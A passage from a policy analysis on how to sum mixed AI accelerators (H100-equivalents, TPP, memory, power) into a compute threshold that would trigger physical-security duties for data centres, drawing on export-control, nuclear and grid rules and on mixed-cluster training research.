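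The B300 is harder to convert because its 4-bit speed is three times its 8-bit speed, rather than twice, so multiplying by the bit length doesn't cancel the gain. Since the export rule takes the highest result, a B300 counts for 1.5 times as much as a B200 with the same 8-bit speed. An operator would reach the invented threshold with about 1,470 B300s by TPP, but about 2,200 by 8-bit speed. The draft treaty defines an H100-equivalent by both a 16-bit speed and a TPP. These give the same count for an H100 but different counts for a B300, so a binding rule would have to drop one of them.

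IFP argues that TPP overstates the performance of newer chips because it treats 4-bit and 8-bit operations as comparable when, for many AI tasks, they are not. In December 2025, IFP knew of no leading company that used Blackwell's extra 4-bit speed to train large models. Faster arithmetic often helps little when a model is producing text, too, because memory speed is usually the limit. The choice of unit can change a policy conclusion. IFP estimated that, if no chips were exported or smuggled, the United States would have 21 times as much computing power from chips made in 2026 as China with Blackwell chips counted at 8 bits, and 49 times as much with them counted at 4 bits. An earlier IFP estimate using TPP gave a ratio of 31.

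That objection is stronger for comparing countries than for guarding a building. A guarding rule concerns what an intruder or a future owner could do with the machines, and developers may learn to use more of the hardware's capabilities. In past cycles, new number formats took three to four years to spread, according to a chart that IFP reproduces from Epoch AI. A perimeter built for B300s in 2026 should still be standing when developers have learned to use 4-bit training, if they ever do. Counting by TPP also prevents the easiest way to evade the rule, which would be to buy chips that are strong only in a format the rule doesn't cover.

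TPP is therefore the better legal unit, and H100-equivalents are a readable way to state it. Under TPP, some operators of the newest chips would have to pay for guards earlier than their real computing power justifies. If 4-bit training does not become common, the authority could cap the conversion at the 8-bit figure.

### Memory and purchase value

Any unit based on processing speed rates the H100 and the H200 as equal, but the H200 has 141 GB of memory and the H100 has 80 GB, according to NVIDIA's H200 data sheet (2023). A server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB, so it can hold the trillion-parameter model that needs two H100 servers. IFP cites NVIDIA's claim that the H200 runs language models up to twice as fast as the H100. NVIDIA slowed down the H20 to comply with export limits, so it counts for only 0.15 of an H100, but IFP finds it highly competitive for its price at running some models.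 An operator could own 33,000 H20s without crossing the invented threshold.

Memory would be a poor unit by itself. An A100 and an H100 each have 80 GB, so the 6,000 A100s in Hall 2 would count for more than the 4,000 H100s in Hall 1. But memory is useful alongside speed. The American rule of January 2026 applies its lighter review only to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Including memory in a facility total is part of the problem of adding different chips.

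Purchase value reflects memory and everything else buyers pay for, and it is close to what a thief wants. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, which would make 5,000 of them worth some $156 million. Auditors and insurers can check such sums, but the same sum buys very different amounts of computing depending on the chip. Based on IFP's median rental prices for eight-chip servers, one H100-equivalent costs $4.36 an hour in an A100 server, $2.82 in an H200 server and $1.95 in a B200 server. If purchase prices follow the same pattern, as IFP assumes, a hall of A100s would reach a dollar threshold with less than half the computing capacity that a hall of B200s would need. Export bans and shortages would also change prices, and therefore the capacity at which the threshold applies, even if no hardware changed.

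### Electrical power

Power is the only one of these units that an authority can check without the operator's help. Grid operators know the size of every large connection, and Scher and colleagues include power monitoring among the ways to find undeclared chips. Lawmakers already use power to set thresholds. The American measures use 20, 50 and 100 megawatts. The UK government's Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, as introduced in November 2025, proposed security duties for data centres with a rated IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if the data centre serves only its owner.

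However, a megawatt supports a different amount of computing with each generation of chips. The next table uses the maximum power that IFP lists for eight-chip servers. The V100 is the generation before the A100. The figures exclude cooling and network equipment, so a real site would achieve less computing per megawatt.

| Server with eight chips | Maximum power (kW) | H100-equivalents per server | H100-equivalents per megawatt | Megawatts for 5,000 H100-equivalents |
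|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 290 | 17 |
| A100 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 390 | 13 |
| H200 | 10.2 | 8.0 | 780 | 6.4 |
| B200 | 14.3 | 18.2 | 1,270 | 3.9 |
| B300, by 8-bit speed | 15.1 | 18.2 | 1,210 | 4.1 |
| B300, by TPP | 15.1 | 27.3 | 1,810 | 2.8 |

A 10-megawatt limit allows about 3,900 H100-equivalents in A100 servers but 12,700 in B200 servers. Replacing A100 servers with B200 servers can therefore more than triple a hall's capacity on the same grid connection. In the invented case, the servers in Hall 1 would draw up to 5.1 megawatts and those in Hall 2 up to 4.9, although an A100 has less than a third of the capacity of an H100.

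A megawatt rule would also count electricity that many sites use for purposes other than AI. A cloud data centre, for example, may use most of its electricity for storage and ordinary processors. Actual consumption would be a worse basis than rated capacity, because operators can turn it down. NVIDIA lists the H100's 700-watt limit as configurable, so an operator could lower it before a measurement and raise it afterwards.

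Megawatts would work better as a first filter. Any site with more than, say, 2.5 megawatts of rated IT load would have to file a list of its chips, and the authority would use their total TPP to decide whether the site needed guards. A site using the servers in the table could not reach 5,000 H100-equivalents below that load. Weather centres and ordinary cloud sites would also have to file, but filing a list costs much less than building a fence. The authority would need to lower the 2.5-megawatt threshold as more efficient chips, such as NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation, came into use.

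## Adding mixed accelerators into one total

A conversion table gives the value of one A100 or MI300X in H100-equivalents, but it doesn't specify how to combine thousands of different chips into a total that an authority can compare with a threshold. Existing rules for computers, radioactive sources and substations suggest several methods. A drafter can add the capacities, add each type's share of its own limit, discount capacity behind weak links, or keep separate totals for capacity and memory and apply the duty if either exceeds its limit. For the 13,000 chips in the invented case, these methods give different results for which buildings need guards.

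The US Commerce Department faced a similar choice when it rated computers for export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) requires a rating to be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and able to produce a single number for each computer. A guarding rule also needs the first three, because the operator will calculate the total and an inspector must be able to repeat the calculation. A drafter may give up the single number, which is a convenience.

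### A plain sum

The simplest rule multiplies the number of chips of each type by the value of one chip and adds the results:

total capacity = (chips of type 1 × H100-equivalents per chip) + (chips of type 2 × H100-equivalents per chip) + …

With dense 16-bit speeds in trillions of operations per second, the invented operator's figures are:

- Hall 1: 4,000 × 989 ÷ 989 = 4,000
- Hall 2: 6,000 × 312 ÷ 989 = 1,893
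- Site B: 3,000 × 1,307.4 ÷ 989 = 3,966

The total is 9,859 H100-equivalents. The next table also shows memory. The invented rule has no memory limit, but the approach in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would set one equal to the memory of 5,000 H100s, or 400,000 GB.

| Group | Chips | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Share of 5,000 | Memory (GB) | Share of 400,000 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
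| Hall 1 | 4,000 H100 | 4,000 | 0.80 | 320,000 | 0.80 |
| Hall 2 | 6,000 A100 | 1,893 | 0.38 | 480,000 | 1.20 |
| Site A (both halls) | 10,000 | 5,893 | 1.18 | 800,000 | 2.00 |
| Site B | 3,000 MI300X | 3,966 | 0.79 | 576,000 | 1.44 |
| Both sites | 13,000 | 9,859 | 1.97 | 1,376,000 | 3.44 |

On capacity, each hall and Site B are below the threshold on their own, but Site A crosses it if its halls count together.

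A plain sum is easy to audit. An inspector can check the halls one at a time in any order, and moving a rack between halls leaves the site's total unchanged. An operator planning a purchase knows that each extra A100 adds 0.315 to the total, whatever else it owns. However, the sum assumes that about 3.2 A100s can stand in for one H100. That is reasonable for chips that a thief will resell and for many small jobs, but more doubtful for one large job, because a mixed cluster may deliver less than the sum of its chips.

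The rule also has to define which chips count toward the total. The Commerce guide leaves out processors reserved as spares, because they add nothing to the computer's speed. The draft treaty counts even broken chips. For physical security, spares should count, because a thief can carry off a boxed accelerator more easily than one bolted into a server.

### Fractions of separate limits

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to add up hazards of different kinds, and its method is in *Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2 Quantities of Radioactive Material* (2013), known as Part 37 in the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 37 measures radioactive material by its activity in terabecquerels (TBq). One TBq is a trillion atomic disintegrations per second. The same activity can do more harm in one substance than in another, so simply adding terabecquerels would be misleading, and Part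 37 gives each of 16 materials its own limits. Security duties begin at Category 2, which starts at 0.3 TBq for cobalt-60 and 1 TBq for caesium-137.

Suppose a hospital keeps 0.18 TBq of cobalt-60 and 0.5 TBq of caesium-137 behind a single barrier. Neither reaches its own limit. The regulation requires the following steps:

1. Add up the activity of each substance, including material inside devices and any loose or bulk material.
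2. Divide each total by the limit for that substance. Here, 0.18 ÷ 0.3 = 0.6 and 0.5 ÷ 1 = 0.5.
3. Add the fractions: 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1.
4. Apply the duties if the result is 1 or more.

The hospital therefore has a Category 2 quantity. The limits for Category 1 are 100 times higher, so the same stock comes to only 0.011 on that scale. The method works for any number of substances. *Radionuclides of Concern*, a guidance sheet from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS), gives the example of a room with californium-252 at 0.6 of its limit, cobalt-60 at 0.6 and plutonium-238 at 0.5, which add up to 1.7.

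A drafter could publish a limit for each type of chip in the same way. If every limit rests on the same measure of throughput, however, the result is the plain sum in another form. The limit for each type would then be:

limit = threshold ÷ H100-equivalents per chip

This gives 5,000 H100s, about 15,849 A100s or about 3,782 MI300Xs. The invented operator's fractions are 0.800, 0.379 and 0.793, which add up to 1.972. Multiplying that by 5,000 gives 9,859 again, apart from rounding. Dividing the number of chips of one type by that type's limit is the same as multiplying it by the value per chip and dividing by the threshold. The sum of fractions therefore always equals total capacity divided by the threshold, so both rules identify the same sites as over the threshold.

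They can still give different results for a site exactly at the threshold if the wording is careless. Part 37 applies when the sum is 1 or more, while the North Carolina sheet, based on an older federal order, applies its controls when the sum exceeds 1. The difference rarely matters for radioactive sources, whose activity falls continuously as they decay. But chips come in whole servers of eight, so an operator can easily own exactly 5,000 H100s. Two servers with 16 H100s in total fall outside the draft treaty's limit only because it covers totals "greater than" 16.

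The sum-of-fractions rule produces a different result when the limits reflect more than throughput. A drafter might set a lower limit for chips with fast links, or base each type's limit on capacity or memory, whichever runs out first. The next table uses the second approach and includes NVIDIA's H200 and Google's TPU v6e, which is fast relative to its 32 GB of memory.

| Chip | Memory per chip (GB) | Chips needed for 5,000 H100-equivalents | Chips needed for 400,000 GB | Lower of the two |
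|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 80 | 15,849 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| AMD MI300X | 192 | 3,782 | 2,083 | 2,083 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 141 | 5,000 | 2,837 | 2,837 |
| Google TPU v6e | 32 | 5,387 | 12,500 | 5,387 |

With these limits, the invented operator's fractions are 0.80, 1.20 and 1.44, for a total of 3.44. This matches the total for memory alone, because none of its three chips reaches the capacity limit before the memory limit.

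The approach fails when one chip type reaches the speed limit first and another reaches the memory limit first. A hall with 3,000 TPU v6e chips and 2,500 A100s, for example, has a total speed of about 3,573 H100-equivalents and 296,000 GB of memory, both less than three quarters of the limits. But the rule adds the TPUs' fraction of the speed limit, 0.557, to the A100s' fraction of the memory limit, 0.5. The sum exceeds 1, so the rule counts the hall as over the threshold. Part 37 avoids this problem because all its limits are based on the same thing, the harm that the radiation can do.

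Separate limits are useful for chips that fit the formula badly. If a new design's peak speed is misleading, the authority can set a limit for it by judgement and add a row to the table. For ordinary accelerators, the table would be a longer way to write the plain sum.

### Discounts in the export rules for computers

From August 1991 to April 2006, US export officials rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP). CTP dealt with both mixed processors and weak links. It first adjusted each processor's speed for the length of the numbers, so a 16-bit operation counted for half as much as a 64-bit one. It then put the processors in order of speed and discounted all but the fastest:

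CTP = fastest processor + (factor × second processor) + (factor × third processor) + …

The factor was 0.75 for processors that shared a memory. For processors joined only by data links, it was 0.75 up to the 32nd, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that. If a processor's links carried less than 20 megabytes per second, its factor fell in proportion. A machine with 300 identical processors, joined only by links of at least that speed, therefore counted as 143 processors.

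The discount accounted for the work processors lose while waiting for data from each other, but it also made the rule harder to apply. According to the Commerce guide, the calculation sometimes needed confidential details of a computer's design, and even experts with those details had trouble agreeing on the result. When the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced CTP in 2006, it called the formula for combining processors unnecessarily complicated and saw no security benefit in the added effort. It had also considered formulas that included memory or link speed, but all the alternatives suggested since 1999 had either raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data than CTP.

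The link factor would also have become outdated. A modern 400 Gbit/s network port carries 50 gigabytes per second, 2,500 times the speed at which CTP stopped reducing the factor. A rule that sets a fixed speed for "weak" links soon treats every link as strong unless it is constantly revised.

The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), dropped the gradual discount for links but kept a weight for the type of processor:

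APP = (weight 1 × speed of processor 1) + (weight 2 × speed of processor 2) + …

The speed is the peak rate of 64-bit arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, have a weight of 0.9, and all others 0.3. Officials chose these weights because vector machines came much closer to their peak speed on the programs that mattered for national security. They described the 0.3 as a rough approximation. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the main export limit in 2006 was 0.75 WT.

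Under APP, an exporter rating a computer that contains both types of processor adds their weighted speeds. If the two types cannot work together effectively, only the faster group counts. In the invented case, this exception would rate Site A at 4,000 H100-equivalents if its H100s and A100s could not share a job, and the site would need no guards. The exception makes sense for rating what one machine can compute, but a thief who steals A100s and H100s from the same building doesn't need them to work together.

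When calculating APP, exporters add up processors joined by specially designed hardware, but not those joined by standard networks such as Ethernet or InfiniBand. A cluster on a standard network counts as its fastest single server. In the Commerce guide's examples, a Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 AMD Opteron processors has an APP of about 1.6 WT, more than twice the 2006 limit, while an Ethernet cluster of four-processor servers has an APP of 0.00624 WT, however many servers it contains. With 256 servers, the cluster would have as many processors as the Cray, running at the same speed, but only 1/256 of its APP.

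In 2006 this exemption kept ordinary business equipment out of the controls. The same exemption in a rule for AI facilities would exclude most of what the drafter wants to cover, because Ethernet and InfiniBand are now the usual links between AI servers. Hall 1's 500 servers would count as a single server with eight H100s.

The weighted sum has stayed in use much longer than the original limit. AMD (2026) still publishes APP values for its server processors under US export rules. Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department uses the same measure in its control list, with a limit of 70 WT, 93 times the US limit of 2006. With a simple formula, regulators can change the limit as technology improves without asking every manufacturer to learn a new calculation.

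A drafter who still wants a link discount could apply it to groups of chips instead of single processors:

total capacity = largest group + (discount factor × second group) + (discount factor × third group) + …

For Site A, that is 4,000 plus some fraction of Hall 2's 1,893. A factor of 0.75 brings the site to 5,420 H100-equivalents, so it needs guards, while a factor of 0.5 brings it to 4,946, so it doesn't. The result changes at a factor of about 0.53, and nobody could tell from a data sheet whether a particular cable's factor should be 0.50 or 0.55. Replacing the cable would also change the total without changing the number of chips or how attractive Hall 2's chips are to thieves. Link speed may help to decide which machines to include in the total, but it is a poor way to decide how much each one counts.

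### Weights in the grid standard

The electricity industry has a rule that adds unlike things together and leads to physical protection. In 2013 somebody fired a rifle at an important substation in Metcalf, California. According to the Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* (2018), the attack led utilities across the country to rethink their security programmes and started the proceedings that produced a mandatory standard, CIP-014. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability rules for the grid, wrote the standard.

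CIP-014 covers transmission substations that operate at 500 kilovolts (kV) or more automatically. For those between 200 and 499 kV, owners calculate a score from the lines that connect the substation to others:

score = 700 × (lines at 200–299 kV) + 1,300 × (lines at 300–499 kV)

The standard applies if the score exceeds 3,000 and the substation connects to at least three others at 200 kV or more. Three 345 kV lines meet the score threshold with 3,900. Four 230 kV lines fall short at 2,800, but five score 3,500. A mixture can also meet the threshold, since two 345 kV lines and one 230 kV line score 3,300. The weights are based on the average load, in megavolt-amperes, that a line of each voltage class carries.

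The formula adds up very coarse scores. Every line from 200 to 299 kV gets the same score, so nobody has to argue over how a manufacturer rounded a rating. A similar rule that sorted all accelerators into three or four bands would work less well, because grid companies build lines at a few standard voltages, whereas chip speeds vary widely and makers have already designed products to fit export limits. A chip just below the edge of a band would count for much less than a nearly identical one just above it. Giving each chip its own value in an official list avoids these jumps, and operators can look up the values just as easily.

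The grid standard is more useful as a model for what happens after the sum is calculated. If a substation scores high, its owner must study whether losing it could make the grid unstable, split it apart or set off a chain of failures, and an independent party must check that study. Only substations whose loss could cause such damage need a security plan. The score can be crude because a more careful test follows. If a compute total alone determines whether a facility needs guards, mistakes in the sum matter more.

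The score is also calculated separately for each substation. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-014-4* (2024), which accompanied a draft revision, proposes that owners also analyse "proximity groups" of substations, including groups with more than one owner.

### Capacity or memory

The last method keeps two totals and never combines them. With the limits used here, a facility needs guards if:

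total capacity exceeds 5,000 H100-equivalents, or total accelerator memory exceeds 400,000 GB

This has the same form as the draft treaty's definition of a covered chip cluster, with limits about 300 times higher. Scher and colleagues consider memory important in training, but less so than operations per second, so they use it only as a second test. One of their examples of a covered cluster is a group of 32 TPU v6e chips, which has nearly 30 H100-equivalents, well over the treaty's limit of 16. A rule based on memory alone would miss this cluster because it has only 1,024 GB, below the limit of 1,280 GB.

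Adding the two shares into a single number would count each chip twice, because every chip has both speed and memory. Hall 1 is at 80 percent of the capacity limit and 80 percent of the memory limit. Adding the shares gives 1.6, which would put the hall well over the threshold even though it is below both limits. For an operator with only H100s, the real limit would fall from 5,000 chips to 2,500. The shares for the hospital's cobalt and caesium can be added because these are separate stocks of material and each adds to the danger, whereas an H100's capacity and memory are two properties of the same chip.

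Averaging the two shares would remove the double counting. Hall 2 would then score 0.79 and Site B 1.12. But an average lets a low share on one measure cancel a high share on the other, and it gives speed and memory equal weight only because the arithmetic is easy. Under an either-or test, the drafter has to justify two limits but doesn't have to decide how many gigabytes are worth one operation per second.

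The memory test changes the result in the invented case. Hall 2 has 480,000 GB of memory and Site B has 576,000 GB, so each crosses the memory threshold on its own, although neither reaches the capacity threshold. Hall 1 has more computing capacity than either of them but crosses neither threshold. If the three locations count separately, the operator has to guard its oldest chips but isn't required to guard Hall 1.

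### Whether to include a memory limit

A limit on throughput alone is incomplete because a chip's usefulness also depends on other properties, including memory. Memory limits the size of the model that a hall can run or train, so an intruder who takes over a hall with plenty of memory can run or train larger models than the hall's total of H100-equivalents suggests.

Memory is also easy to verify, because the figure doesn't depend on number formats or sparsity. But the inspector has to record the exact version of each chip, because NVIDIA sold the A100 with either 40 or 80 GB at the same peak 16-bit speed. If Hall 2 held the 40 GB version, it would have 240,000 GB and fall below the memory limit, even though its computing capacity would be unchanged.

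However, a memory limit based on the H100 is stricter than it looks. An operator with only A100s would reach it at the computing capacity of 1,577 H100s, one with only MI300Xs at about 2,754, and one with only H200s at 2,837. The memory limit would trigger the duty for all three before they reached the stated threshold of 5,000 H100-equivalents. A government that chose 5,000 after weighing the cost of guards against the risk would impose that cost on much smaller facilities. The problem would grow if new chips gained memory faster than speed.

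The objection is stronger for older hardware. Hall 2 has 38 percent of the threshold capacity, and its chips are less valuable to a smuggler than newer ones. Many universities and smaller companies buy such equipment second-hand, and they would be least able to pay for guards. Definitions are also a problem, as the export officials found with their own proposals. In some recent systems, an accelerator can use the ordinary processor's memory over a very fast link, and the rule would have to state whether that memory counts.

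A memory limit also doesn't solve the problem of stolen weights, which still needs its own trigger. It is useful only against unauthorised use of running machines, where it adds something to a capacity limit but can be much looser than a limit set from the H100's ratio.

The plain sum is therefore the best basis for the capacity threshold, but a second, looser limit on memory is worth adding. One option is to use the H200's ratio of 141 GB per H100-equivalent, which would put the limit at 705,000 GB for 5,000 H100-equivalents. Hall 2 and Site B would each fall below it. Site A as a whole, with 800,000 GB, would exceed it, but Site A already crosses the capacity threshold if its halls count together. The memory limit would still catch a hall with far more memory than is usual for its speed, and most cases would still depend on the capacity threshold.

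## How much of its summed capacity a mixed cluster delivers

The plain sum for Site A in the invented case is 5,893 H100-equivalents, assuming that every chip works at its peak speed. No cluster achieves this on a real training run. A heterogeneous cluster, one with more than one type or generation of accelerator, can fall further short because its fast chips may have to wait for its slow ones. With badly chosen settings, Site A's 10,000 chips would train a model more slowly than its 4,000 H100s could alone. A drafter therefore has to decide whether the threshold applies to the chips' summed peak speed or to the speed the cluster delivers.

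### Waiting for the slowest chip

Operators rarely mix chips by choice. *Zorse* (Guo, 2025) explains that many organisations pool different generations of GPUs because they cannot get or afford enough of one type.

Developers usually train large models synchronously, which means that all the chips finish one step before any of them starts the next. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, every worker (a chip or a small group of chips) holds a full copy of the model. A training step then goes as follows:

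1. Each worker receives its own share of a batch of training examples.
2. It calculates how the model's parameters should change to fit those examples better. Engineers call this set of changes a gradient.
3. The workers average their gradients over the network.
4. Every worker applies the same average, so the copies stay identical.

The third stage cannot finish until the slowest worker has sent its gradient. If all workers receive equal shares, the cluster therefore runs at the speed of its slowest chip:

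delivered capacity = number of chips × speed of the slowest chip

With equal shares, Site A delivers 10,000 × 312 ÷ 989, or about 3,155 H100-equivalents. Each H100 finishes its share in 32 percent of the time an A100 needs and then sits idle. The operator would do better to switch off Hall 2, since the H100s alone provide 4,000. Hall 2 would need about 8,680 A100s, rather than 6,000, before the combined cluster could outperform Hall 1 alone.

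Giving each chip work in proportion to its speed fixes this. If each H100 gets 3.17 examples for every one an A100 gets, all the chips finish at the same time, and the ceiling rises to their summed capacity of 5,893.

Engineers can also divide the model instead of the examples. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group, so a faster group can take more layers. *MemX* (2026) describes this as the common way to balance different generations of one maker's chips. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers, which requires such frequent communication that engineers usually keep it within one server.

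### What lowers the ceiling

Memory is the first obstacle. Strati, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sailor* that a share of work that suits a chip's speed may not fit in its memory, and that one chip running out can make the whole job fail. Engineers can move some data to the ordinary processor's memory, or discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, but both take extra time.

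Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *H2* how large this loss can be. At the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, they trained a 100-billion-parameter model separately on each of four types of chip, using 256 chips each time. They did not name the chips' makers. They measured speed in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed relative to an A100 | Memory (GB) | Measured tokens per second per chip |
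|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 1 | 96 | 136.9 |
| B | 0.5 to 1 | 64 | 143.7 |
| C | Under 0.5 | 32 | 46.2 |
| D | 1.5 to 2 | 32 | 99.5 |

Chip D has by far the highest peak speed, but chips A and B processed about 40 percent more text than chip D did. Tang and colleagues attribute this to chip D's small memory and slow communication. In a cluster with equal numbers of all four chips, chip D would account for more than 37 percent of the peak speed but only 23 percent of the measured speed. A threshold based on peak ratings would overcount such a chip, at least for training a model this large.

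Slow links also reduce what a cluster delivers. *HexiScale* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that splitting each layer across three servers connected by Ethernet at one gigabyte per second would add 1.88 seconds of communication per layer, compared with 0.01 seconds over NVIDIA's fast links inside a server. A slow cable between two halls affects pipeline parallelism less, because each group of chips exchanges results only with its neighbours.

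Combining chips from different makers, as the operator would if it added Site B's AMD chips to a job, causes more trouble than combining chip generations. Each maker supplies its own software for exchanging data between chips, and *HetCCL* (2026) identifies this communication as a source of inefficiency in mixed clusters. *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that training runs often hung until after extensive debugging, even though the two makers' communication software has similar programming interfaces.

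Chips from different makers can also give slightly different results for the same multiplication, because they arrange the data and order the additions differently. Tang and colleagues checked the size of this effect by training a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of their four chips and on an A100. The model's error on the four chips differed from its error on the A100 by 0.4 to 1.2 percent on average, within their limit of 1.5 percent.

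Number formats can matter even when one company makes all the chips. The A100's 8-bit mode handles only whole numbers, so the operator might train at 8 bits on the H100s and at 16 bits on the A100s. Each A100 would then be worth 0.16 of an H100. Site A's ceiling would drop to 4,946 H100-equivalents, just below the invented threshold, although the site would be training faster than before.

### Results from mixed clusters

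Four experiments give an idea of how much capacity survives. Their percentages are not directly comparable, because each team chose a different baseline.

| Experiment | Hardware | Model size (parameters) | Baseline | Share of baseline reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strati and colleagues | 16 A100s and 16 V100s | 350 million | Sum of peak speeds, scaled from 16 A100s | 82% |
| Yan and colleagues | 32 to 56 NVIDIA GPUs of three or four types | 7 to 30 billion | A800s with about the same total peak speed, on Ethernet | 83% on average, 101% at best |
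| Hu and colleagues | 8 NVIDIA H200s and 8 AMD MI325Xs | 7 and 8 billion | Speed per chip of the H200s alone | 94% and 98% |
| Tang and colleagues | 768 chips of three types; 1,024 of four types | 100 billion | Sum of the speeds measured for each type alone | 109% and 104% with larger batches; 90% and 77% with the original batch size |

The 82 percent for Strati and colleagues comes from their finding that adding 16 V100s to 16 A100s made training 1.15 times as fast. A V100's peak speed is about 0.4 of an A100's, so going by peak speed, training should have been about 1.4 times as fast. The cluster therefore gained less than two fifths of the added rated capacity. Adding 16 A100s in a second zone of the same cloud region instead made training 1.87 times as fast, out of a possible 2. The model was tiny by current standards, and a larger one might behave differently.

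The mixed AMD and NVIDIA cluster came close to the combined speed its two servers reached separately, but fell short of their combined peak ratings. The MI325X has a peak 16-bit speed 1.32 times that of the H200. In these tests, however, the AMD server alone reached only about 97 percent of the NVIDIA server's speed on one model and 92 percent on the other, so Hu and colleagues gave the AMD chips fewer layers. If the reported figures are speeds per chip (the mixed cluster had twice as many chips as either server), it reached 85 and 81 percent of the speed the peak ratings predicted. Most of the shortfall came from the AMD chips' performance with that software, and very little from mixing.

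Tang and colleagues could get a result above 100 percent because they compared their cluster with measured speeds, which were already well below the peak. Mixing let them put the chips with the most memory in the early stages of the pipeline, which need more of it, and chips with less memory in later stages, where they could avoid the time-consuming workarounds. The advantage disappeared when the whole mixed cluster shared a batch no larger than the one each 256-chip cluster had used, probably because each chip then had too little work to cover the waiting between stages.

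In the first three experiments, the mixed clusters mostly delivered a little over four fifths of their summed peak ratings. The agreement is partly luck, given how much the hardware and models differed, and none of the experiments used more than 56 chips. Still, the results are much closer to the plain sum than to the 54 percent that Site A would deliver with equal shares.

### DiLoCo and training without lockstep

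DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, makes the machines wait for each other less often. It divides them into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. The learners train separately for a number of steps, H, and then compare how far their copies have moved:

average change = sum over all learners of (parameters at the start − parameters after H steps) ÷ number of learners

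A second training algorithm uses this average to update a shared copy, which goes back to every learner. Exchanging updates every H steps reduces total traffic by a factor of H. But in the original version, all learners still wait for the slowest one at each exchange.

Google DeepMind removed that wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). A program called the syncer, running on ordinary processors, holds the shared copy in 24 fragments. At each step it collects one fragment from the learners and sends back an updated version while they keep training. The syncer can proceed with a single learner's update, but it waits briefly for others if time allows, a delay the team calls a grace window. It also gives more weight to learners that have processed more tokens.

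The team tested this on a mixed cluster with a two-billion-parameter model. Four learners ran on one type of Google TPU and four on another. The results table lists these as v6e and v5p, but the accompanying text has v5e for the first. The slowest learner was 18 percent behind the fastest, and the team added another 10 percent of artificial variation.

| Setting | Time spent on useful work | Average score on text tests | Average score on image tests |
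|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Proceed with one, no grace window | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Proceed with one, with grace window | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Without the grace window, the chips stayed busy but produced a worse model, so measuring how busy they were would have overstated what the cluster achieved. With the window, the chips were busy the whole time and the model was about as good as when every learner waited. The 100 percent figure is the share of time spent on useful steps, during which chips can still run well below their peak speed.

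An H100 is more than three times as fast as an A100, a far larger gap than 18 percent, but the operator can compensate by putting more chips in each A100 group. Site A could form four learners of 1,000 H100s each and two of 3,000 A100s each. Each A100 learner would be worth 946 H100s, only 5 percent less than an H100 learner. Even if all six waited for the slowest, the cluster could deliver up to 5,679 H100-equivalents, or 96 percent of the plain sum.

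DiLoCo can also run over much slower links. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the work (Douillard, 2026), reports that the method needed 0.84 Gbit/s across eight data centres in simulation, against 198 Gbit/s for ordinary data parallelism. The technical paper shows that both figures are for keeping the chips computing 95 percent of the time, and that the lower one depends on compressing the updates to 4 bits per number. At 16 bits, the method needs 3.3 Gbit/s.

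In a real run, the team trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. The comparison is somewhat contrived, according to the paper, because a company planning a large conventional run would arrange faster links in advance. The most advanced models are far larger than any in these tests, so it is uncertain how well the method works for them.

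### Theoretical or measured capacity

Fairness is an argument for basing the threshold on measured performance. Suppose Site A's operator can't get its two generations of chip to work together efficiently, and its best joint run delivers 4,000 H100-equivalents. Under a rule based on peak ratings, Site A has to pay for guards, while a neighbour with 4,500 H100s and a faster cluster does not.

However, mixing chips reduces output only when they share one job. If Hall 1 trains one model while Hall 2 trains another or answers customers' questions, neither waits for the other, and the site's output is close to the sum of the two halls' separate capacities. An intruder who took over the site could divide it in the same way.

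Measured capacity is also easy to dispute, because it depends on the test. Tang and colleagues raised their three-type cluster from 90 to 109 percent by changing the batch size. In another of their tests, on 1,408 chips, dividing the layers uniformly made each step take 26 percent longer. Yan and colleagues estimated that the same eight GPUs would need 41.5 seconds per step with standard software and 25.6 seconds with theirs. Companies normally tune for the highest benchmark score, but an operator hoping to avoid a guarding duty would want a low one. To prove that a poor result was deliberate, the authority would need engineers who could find a better configuration for that mixture of chips.

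Running the test also costs money, whereas checking a peak total takes only a chip list and a multiplication. At the rental prices that the Institute for Progress collected, and counting an H100 at the H200's price, each hour of testing would use about $20,000 of machine time at Site A. An operator of this size can afford that, but the specialists' time could cost more, and the operator would have to repeat the test after any major change.

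A more serious problem is that new software can raise measured capacity without adding chips. At the 81 to 85 percent of peak ratings found in the AMD and NVIDIA tests, Site A would deliver between about 4,790 and 4,980 H100-equivalents and be exempt from the duty. A software update that made training 5 percent faster would put it over the threshold. Software can also produce larger gains. In Google DeepMind's simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, standard training spent 27 percent of the time on useful work. Software that could continue with fewer chips raised this to 58 percent, and Decoupled DiLoCo raised it to 88 percent.

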